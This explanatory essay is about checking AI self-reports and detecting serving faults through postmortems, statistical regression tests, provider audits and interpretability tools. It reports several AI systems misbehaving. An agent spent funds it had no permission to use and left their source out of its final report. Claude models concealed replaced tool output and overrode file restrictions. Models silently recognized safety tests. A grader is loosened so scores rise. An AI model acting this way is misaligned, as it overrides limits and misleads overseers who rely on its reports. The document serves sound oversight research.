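An agent that runs real tools and reads real logs can still reach the wrong diagnosis. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported results on OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 software failures from a telecom company, a bank and an online marketplace. For each failure, a model has to search a large collection of logs and measurements to identify which component failed, when the failure began and why. Opus 4.6 got all of this right in 117 cases, up from 90 for its predecessor, and scored zero in 136. These were other organizations' systems, but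 finding a fault in a model's own servers takes the same kind of inference.

Anthropic also reports in the same system card that it used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. It judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of this kind, and had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.

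The second reason is weaker if any of the tests supporting it ran on software the model had helped repair. Anthropic also expected the problem to grow, because teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Such a change could distort the results even if the model has no hidden goal. Suppose a grading program rejects 10 of 100 correct answers because they end with an extra space. A model could repair the program by removing the space before comparing the answers. It could also make the program accept any reply that contains the right number, including replies that list several guesses. Both changes would stop the false rejections and raise the score, but after the second, the test would no longer measure what it was supposed to measure. A reviewer could find the difference by running both versions of the program on deliberately wrong answers.

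GPT-5.3-Codex's report on its own productivity needs similar care because the model chose which patterns to count as signs of progress and user satisfaction. A researcher could check these choices by reading a random sample of sessions and comparing their own judgements with the counts.

### Checks a user can make

A user can first look for a record of a tool call, which many coding agents display along with the output. The record has to come from the software, because a model can write something that looks like a log in its reply.

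An agent's closing summary cannot replace this record. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model completed a task using funds it had no permission to spend, and it left their source out of its final report. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, OpenAI discovered this three months later.

Many consumer chatbots don't show a detailed record of what they did. A user can then check with the message's intended recipient, as Adler did when he contacted OpenAI. If the chatbot gave a case number, the user can check it by asking someone at the company to find the case.

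Users can also ask the model the same neutrally worded question in several fresh sessions. This works best for general questions, such as whether the chatbot can report a conversation to its developer, because a fresh session usually lacks the details of the earlier one. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, since a model may repeat the same invented answer. If it gives that answer in 80% of sessions, five sessions will all produce it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

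A variation on the giraffe story can test an agent's explanation of its own actions. A user who wants to know why an agent deleted a file can open another session, describe a deletion that never happened, and ask why the agent did it. If the model explains the imaginary deletion just as readily, its explanation of the real one deserves little trust.

Specific values are often the easiest part of a report to verify. A clock was enough to refute o3's claim that it had spent a weekend reading. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the Replit agent's claims. But a challenge in the chat might only have produced another apology, while trying the rollback could have shown whether it worked. When an attempt might destroy data, it is safer to try it on a copy.

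If a chatbot reports a figure that nobody has defined, such as "reasoning integrity: 98%", the user can ask which program calculated it and from what data.

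## What a laboratory's diagnostic script would test

People outside the company that serves a model can test little more than its replies. The company's own engineers have the weight files, the processors, the logs and the exact text that the software sends to the model, and they can write a script that checks each of these. Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of their checks in postmortems, the reports that engineers write after a fault, and researchers have published others. With some guesses from ordinary engineering practice, a script to run on every server might look like this:

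```
checksum(weight_files)               ==  checksum_recorded_at_release
multiply(test_matrices)              ==  stored_answers
gap(served_tokens, reference_copy)   <   token_tolerance
[server_pool, sampling, prompt]      ==  approved_values
score(fixed_questions)               >   baseline - margin
gap(activations, reference_copy)     <   activation_tolerance
log(ask_model("Is anything wrong with your processing?"))
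```

Every line except the last compares a measurement with an expected value and raises an alarm if the comparison fails. The reference copy is the same model running on hardware and software that the engineers trust.

### Files and processors

A checksum is a short value that a program computes from a file. With a good checksum function, changing a single weight almost certainly changes the value, so comparing it with the recorded value exposes a damaged, incomplete or wrong file. The comparison would have exposed the noise that Fan and colleagues wrote into layer 30 of their copy, provided the noise was in the saved file. It misses errors that arise after the server loads the weights into memory. It also misses training faults, because the recorded value was computed from the faulty weights.

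The `multiply` line gives each processor calculations with known answers. Some processors occasionally return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. If the test matrices contain small whole numbers, there is no rounding, so the results should match the known answers exactly. A short test will still miss rare faults. If a defective processor gets one multiplication in a million wrong, a test of 10,000 multiplications detects the fault only about 1% of the time.

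Neither company mentions checksums or routine known-answer tests in its postmortems, so these two lines are inferences. OpenAI has documented a looser hardware check. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated complaints that the programming agent had got worse. The team scored the model on each type of hardware, noticed slight performance problems on some older machines and removed those machines. Tibo doesn't say whether they were making arithmetic errors.

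A program can give wrong results even when the processor running it works correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes overlapping faults from August and September 2025. One was a bug in the compiler that translates code into machine instructions for Google's TPU chips. The bug sometimes made approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens, return completely wrong results. Engineers reproduced the error in a small program that gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a known-answer test could in principle have caught it.

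The test might well have passed, because the error appeared only for some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also came and went depending on the surrounding operations and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Settings, routing and the system prompt

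Another 2025 fault was in routing, the choice of a server for each request. On August 5, Anthropic's software began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for conversations of up to a million tokens, at first affecting 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

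A script that compared the length of each request with the type of server that received it could have caught this early, without anyone reading the model's answers. It would have needed logs of live traffic, because a test that connects directly to a server bypasses the routing.

Comparing settings with approved values does not reveal mistakes in the approved values themselves. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes. Two of them were deliberate, so the software was running with the settings Anthropic had chosen. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final response.

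The other change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. To catch this, a script would have to leave a session idle for over an hour, resume it for several turns, and compare the text the model received with the text it should have received. Most automated tests start fresh sessions, so they would never trigger the bug.

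The bug passed several human and automated code reviews as well as Anthropic's tests, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code for context, while Opus 4.6 did not find it. Finding the bug took no introspection, as in the earlier Codex examples.

OpenAI reports that its Codex team directly compared the raw tokens that reached the model through several versions of the intermediate software, covering a period of months. The team found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools and concluded, after more analysis, that they did not affect performance. It also removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, to reduce the number of combinations in which a fault could go unnoticed.

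### Why healthy servers disagree

An exact comparison works for files and settings but usually fails for the model's computation, because a healthy server does not always reproduce its own results. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then rounds 100 + 0.8 to 101.

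The order in which a language model's software adds numbers can depend on other people's requests. The software may split its sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes with the number of people using the server. In a 2025 article that Willison quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines says this varying load is the main reason nearly all language model services give varying outputs for the same input.

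The differences are tiny and change the answer only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Chugh recounts an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, a setting at which the software always picks the highest-scoring token. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, answers that had diverged stayed different, and the experiment produced 80 different answers.

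In mixture-of-experts models, rounding can also change the routing. Suppose a router picks the eight experts with the highest scores, and the eighth and ninth scores are 0.0501 and 0.0500. A rounding difference can swap the two, which can change the token's activations far more than the original rounding did. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) adds that experts have limited capacity, so the other requests in a batch can also affect which experts a token gets.

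Engineers can remove much of this variation by writing code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines published such code and used it to get repeatable results from a smaller Qwen model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this works when the model, software and device stay the same. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, so comparing results between them still requires a tolerance.

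Rounding can also cause a real fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token. Some operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding the top-k bug.

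### Setting a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues run the served copy's answer through the reference copy to find which token the reference copy would have picked at each position, given the same preceding text. This takes one forward pass for the whole answer, which is faster than generating it. If each copy generated its own answer, a near-tie between two tokens could lead the copies to pick different ones, making the rest of the two texts impossible to compare.

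Sampling involves random numbers, but programs generate these from a starting number called a seed, and two programs with the same seed get the same numbers. In the sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues study, the software adds a random number *g* to each token's score *ℓ*, after multiplying it by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. If the server picked token *s* and the reference copy would have picked token *r*, then

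gap = (*ℓᵣ* + *T* · *gᵣ*) − (*ℓₛ* + *T* · *gₛ*),

with all the scores taken from the reference copy. The gap is zero when both copies pick the same token, which happened for over 98% of tokens in their experiments. A near-tie might give a gap of 0.01, while a token that the reference copy considers a poor choice might give a gap of 3. Single tokens tell engineers little, so the script averages the gap over many of them.

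To set the tolerance, engineers can run the correct model on every combination of chips and software they consider acceptable. They record the average gaps and choose a limit above, for example, 99% of them. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from two types of graphics chip and from different ways of dividing a model between chips. They then deliberately introduced faults into three open models.

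One fault was 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The method detected it within 300 tokens with an AUROC above 0.999. AUROC here measures how well the score separates healthy runs from faulty ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Storing the key-value cache in 8 bits was a subtler fault and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

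Accepting more kinds of healthy setup makes the test less sensitive. When the researchers pooled runs from different chips for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the average gap could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. It also did not detect a simulated bug that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Both problems became detectable when the two copies ran on matching hardware and software, or when the researchers gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

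Deciding which setups count as healthy is partly a matter of judgement. For the same Qwen model, software from Hugging Face produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, although nobody had introduced a fault. Karvonen and colleagues left this software out of their main pool and argue that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes measuring each run's distance from an ideal calculation at full precision. According to the paper, rounding errors should produce a stable spread of distances, and a substituted or heavily quantized model should produce distinctly larger ones. This gives engineers a neutral reference, but they still have to choose how large a distance to accept.

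This comparison seems better suited to the top-k bug than any other line in the script, since a server that drops the most probable token will often pick one that the reference copy scores much lower. It might also have caught the remaining 2025 fault, in which a misconfiguration sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't fit, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. To catch either fault, the script would have had to sample the affected servers while the fault was active. The method is documented as research, and its code is public. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic uses the method.

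### Scoring a fixed set of questions

Both companies document regression tests, which score a new version on fixed questions and compare the result with an earlier score. A regression test can catch faults that nobody anticipated, including badly chosen settings, because it measures the quality of the answers. Its weakness is that a model can score lower by chance, because of the questions it got or the way its answers were sampled.

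Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, and engineers want to detect a fall to 88%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none, and they want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If they score each version on its own random sample of questions, the number they need in each sample is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

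The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, counting changes in both directions, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation of the two scores, and the denominator is the square of the fall. With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.88, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 questions in each sample. With 500 in each, the typical chance difference between the two scores would be about 2 percentage points, as large as the fall.

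Engineers need fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. Most questions are easy or hard for both versions, and these cancel out. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence of a change. If *d* is the share of such questions, the formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Suppose 4% of questions go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The fall is still 2 points and *d* is 0.06, so about 1,170 questions are enough. If the two versions' answers were unrelated, *d* would be 0.196 and the formula would again give about 3,800.

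The same arithmetic suggests why a regression test could easily have missed Anthropic's routing fault in its first weeks. Suppose the model normally scored 90%, and every misrouted request produced a wrong answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score would fall only to 89.3%, and detecting that drop would take about 28,000 questions in each independent sample. In the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, the score would fall to 75.6%, and about 100 questions would be enough. The real drop must have been smaller, since misrouted requests got worse answers but not always wrong ones.

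Anthropic says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final result misses them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. In response, the company developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

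The April 2026 instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after release. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code.

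The Codex team came to a similar view about its staff and moved everyone at OpenAI to the setup customers had. It also extended its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. The team's investigation found no single large fault, but it did find a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may produce. The bug made Codex switch languages mid-answer and affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so a regression test of ordinary size would probably have missed it.

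In May 2026, OpenAI's head of Codex announced that his team had fixed two issues that could explain a recent decline in GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026), an article on a small news site. OpenAI did not say what the issues were, so outsiders can't tell which kind of test would have caught them.

More frequent testing brings more false alarms. A script that runs every day at the 5% significance level will report a change about 18 times a year even if the system hasn't changed, and about half of these false alarms will look like improvements. Engineers can require a second failure before they act, but this slows their response.

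Complete failures are much easier to detect than poor answers. On February 12, 2026, a faulty deployment made some of the servers behind ChatGPT reject requests, and the rate of successful requests fell by about 35%. OpenAI (2026) reports that service fully recovered within 20 minutes. A request that gets a worse answer still counts as successful, and Anthropic's routing fault lasted about a month.

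### Checking a provider from outside

Many companies sell access to open models that they did not develop, and a customer may want to know whether a provider serves the model it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a problem of comparing the provider's answers with those the named model would give. The provider might, deliberately or by accident, use a smaller model from the same family, such as one with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion. Karvonen and colleagues report that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared companies that served the model and found that some matched its own version by only 61% to 72% on rough measures of tool use. Substitution, quantization or a software error could cause such a low match.

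Customers can use the gap method themselves if the model's weights are public. They send requests at a temperature of 0, which removes the need for a shared seed, and replay the answers through their own copy. Other tests work with random sampling. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each answer from the provider with many answers from a local copy, usually about 100. If both come from the same model, the provider's answers should rank high, low and in the middle of the local ones equally often.

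Honest providers complicate this because they usually choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, mostly without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these choices from substitution. It assumes that a provider's settings make all its answers somewhat more or less surprising to the named model, whereas occasional substitution adds individual answers that stay surprising.

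The test scores how surprising each answer is, in standard deviations from what the named model would be expected to produce. It then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, the researchers generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of honest batches stay at or below, then used the highest as the limit.

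The researchers tried the test on 26 services that they classed as honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They also simulated providers that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. Two older tests, including the rank-based one, never detected the 10% substitution in short answers after the researchers adapted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

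The test in *API-TAIL* mostly missed substitution by the previous Qwen release of the same size when that release was served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When another company served the same release, the test detected 10% substitution 69% of the time. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that no closely related model has been substituted. The test also requires the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on Claude or GPT models.

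For those models, customers depend largely on what the company discloses, and some switches are deliberate. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that in June 2026 researchers found Anthropic was quietly limiting Claude Fable 5 when people used it to develop AI models. Anthropic apologized and said it would visibly send such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. A laboratory's own script would have passed the hidden limits, because the settings matched what the company had approved.

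Logs can sometimes show that one model has been switched for another. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a programmer who had noticed slower and different answers turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the response record. Users of Claude Code similarly complained that it passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. According to InfoQ (2026), this was visible only in detailed logs. Such records are better evidence than the model's own answer, although a dishonest provider could falsify them.

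### Activations and the model's own answer

Inside the laboratory, engineers can compare activations as well as tokens. Karvonen and colleagues multiply each activation vector by a fixed random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. They measure the distance between the served copy's reduced vector and the reference copy's. This method detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens with an AUROC above 0.999, because quantization changes the activations even when both copies pick the same token.

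The comparison misses faults in sampling, which happens after the forward pass. If a server computes the right probabilities and then drops the best token, its activations still match those of a reference copy given the same text. The comparison also doesn't show what a difference means. A laboratory could add probes for particular properties, such as signs that the model recognizes a test, but it would have to build and check each probe separately.

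The last line of the script is a question to the model about whether anything is wrong. Including it is speculative because neither company's postmortems describe using such a question to detect a serving fault. The script also has no expected answer to compare with the reply. For several of the real faults, it is hard to see what the model could have reported. A request sent to the wrong server contains the same words as one sent to the right server. If the sampling software drops the most probable token, later forward passes receive the token it picked instead, with no sign of the error.

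A model might notice a Thai word in its own English answer, because it reads the answer as it writes. A simple program that searches for unexpected characters can do the same with less computation, and Anthropic added this kind of test. Claude might also have noticed that its earlier reasoning was missing if it had known the reasoning should be there.

Engineers could still log the model's reply, since doing so takes almost no effort and the reply might change when something breaks. They would need experiments with known faults to find out, and until then a reply that reports no problem should not override a failure found by another line of the script. The rest of the script treats the model as the thing being tested. Even the fixed questions are about subjects such as mathematics or code, so the script would work just as well on a model that always said it was fine.

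## Tools that read a model's internal activity

Comparing a server's activations with those of a reference copy can reveal that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what the activations mean. Researchers have built other tools to interpret them. Depending on the tool, the output is a score for one property, a list of words or a paragraph of description. Laboratories mostly use these tools to find information that a model represents internally but that doesn't appear in its output, such as that it is probably being tested.

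### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. If *h* is the activation vector, *w* the probe's own weights and *b* a constant, then

score = *w* · *h* + *b*, and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Suppose *h* is (3, 0.5, 2), *w* is (1, −2, 0.5) and *b* is −1. The score is 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers. Researchers collect activations with labels such as "test" and "not a test", then adjust *w* and *b* until the probe's probabilities fit the labels.

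A quicker method is to use the difference between two average activations as *w*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a probe of this kind for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) Anthropic averaged the activations on prompts that called the situation a test and on matched prompts that did not, then took the difference. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with another of the company's tools.

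Badly chosen examples can also make a probe detect the wrong thing. If all the prompts in one group contain the phrase "this is a test", the probe may mainly detect that phrase.

### The logit lens

At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies its last activation vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the activation *h* from some middle layer:

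logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)).

"Norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a list of tokens ranked by probability, roughly what the model would predict next if it skipped its remaining layers.

The logit lens takes very little work to use because researchers don't have to choose a property or train anything. But it relies on middle layers storing information in the same format as the last one. This is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model, where the lists tend to make sense, but lists from earlier layers often don't.

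### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on, and approximates each activation as

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …,

with nearly all of the amounts *a* equal to zero. Training rewards it for rebuilding activations accurately from few parts. Researchers call these parts features. They come without names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. The someone is often another language model.

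Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness, sampled training transcripts, and flagged those in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

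In one flagged transcript, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model planned this. The label comes from the texts that activate the feature and doesn't establish that the model felt guilty. The label was still useful to Anthropic, which worried that rewarding the episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions.

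Other laboratories have built sparse autoencoders. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 in 2024. In 2025, its researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was more active after fine-tuning in a narrow domain had made the model misbehave in other domains. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models.

### Emotion and persona vectors

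Researchers can also start from a concept and look for its direction in the model's activations. To find an emotion vector, Anthropic compares a model's activations on stories about characters who feel the emotion with its activations on other stories. To find a persona vector, it compares activations from models prompted to act with different personalities. Researchers then measure how far an activation points along the vector. They can also add the vector to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, and see what changes.

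Steering is a useful check because the names given to vectors can mislead. Anthropic took transcripts in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut them off just before the destructive act and let the model continue. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions more common, while adding vectors for frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting.

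A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was just as hard to interpret. Strengthening it made the model less likely to search a computer's memory for passwords and more likely to refuse the task. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary methods instead. An engineer could not tell from a high reading alone whether the model was about to do something risky or refuse.

### The Jacobian lens

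The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects the logit lens for the change of format between layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking what a small change to an activation would do to the rest of the computation. If changing a number in layer 40 by 0.01 changes a number in the final layer by 0.02, the ratio is 2. The table of all such ratios is a matrix called the Jacobian. The ratios depend on the text, so the researchers average them over a thousand texts, and over the effects on the current position and all later ones:

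*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ, position *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

They then read an activation from layer ℓ with

Jacobian lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) · *h*)).

If *J*(ℓ) leaves the activation unchanged, this method is the same as the logit lens. Otherwise, the output is still a ranked list of tokens, but it contains words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, on average over many texts. These words need not come next, and the model may never say them.

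Each word has its own vector at each layer, so researchers can swap one word for another in the model's activations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

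In another example, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the lens listed "length" in earlier layers and "forty" in later ones, along with near misses such as 39 and 41. A follow-up showed that a model can use a count that the lens doesn't list. When the model only had to continue a passage and break its lines at the right width, it did so correctly, but the lens listed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

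Gurnee and colleagues call the set of patterns that a few of these word vectors can build the J-space. It usually holds about 25 active word vectors at a time and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. They compare it to the global workspace, from the neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find several close similarities. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

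To find out what the J-space does, the researchers removed the ten most active word vectors at every position in a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on questions like the spider one fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify text as positive or negative, and find answers in a passage. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

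Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) claims that if you ask Claude what it is thinking about, it will tell you what is in the J-space. In one test, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

Some link of this kind is expected, because the lens is designed to find patterns that make the model say particular words. A comparison within the same experiment is better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. They rescaled both parts to the same strength and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the inside part brought the new word into the model's top five answers in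 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

So the J-space does seem to supply what the model reports in such tests. But a model can leave out something it could have said, so "it will tell you" is too strong. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't disclose the replacement. The lens listed "secret" just after the wrong output appeared. The line-breaking result also suggests that if a fault affects only processing that bypasses the J-space, the model may be unable to describe it even when asked directly.

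The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the words on a list are related, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the main claims but predicts that the lens will be useful mostly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour.

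### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words leaves a lot to the reader. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, produce several short paragraphs about a single activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method in terms of three copies of one language model:

- The target is the model under study. Its weights stay fixed, and researchers record its activations.
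- The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there is nothing to compare the verbalizer's text with. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by scoring the round trip. They take an activation from one layer of the target and put it into the verbalizer's prompt in the place where a word's vector would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation, reads the description and produces a vector. The score is

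1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the mean squared error is 0.3 and the mean squared distance from the average activation is 1.0, the score is 0.7.

Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the verbalizer on new activations, rewarding it when the reconstructor closely reproduced them, and the scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

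A description could score well without being true or even readable, for example if the two copies had developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Individual statements are much less reliable. While the target was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the verbalizer wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Its claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. More training did not make false claims less common.

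These errors are easy to catch because anyone can check them against the passage. A claim such as "the model is planning to deceive the user" may be wrong just as often, but there is no text to check it against.

The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics chips. Applying the method to every token of a 10,000-token transcript would generate about 5 million tokens of description, so researchers usually apply it to selected passages. Probes and sparse autoencoders need far less computation to run over a whole training process.

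### Models that suspect a test without saying so

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Some models write that a scenario looks like a test, but a model may also recognize a test silently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for silent recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a grading model look for statements that the situation was an evaluation. They flagged a transcript if any description contained such a statement.

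According to Anthropic, this method flagged 16% of runs in a test of whether Claude does destructive things while programming, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned a test in those runs. The method also flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary chats from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

The percentages depend heavily on the rule that one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and these errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. But the ordinary chats went through the same procedure and were rarely flagged, so such errors can't easily explain 16% or 26%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still warn against reading the figures as the share of runs in which the model believed it was in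 a test, and recommend using them to compare tests.

The tool also missed awareness that the model had put in writing. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool's descriptions showed that suspicion. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a long answer, but even those for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

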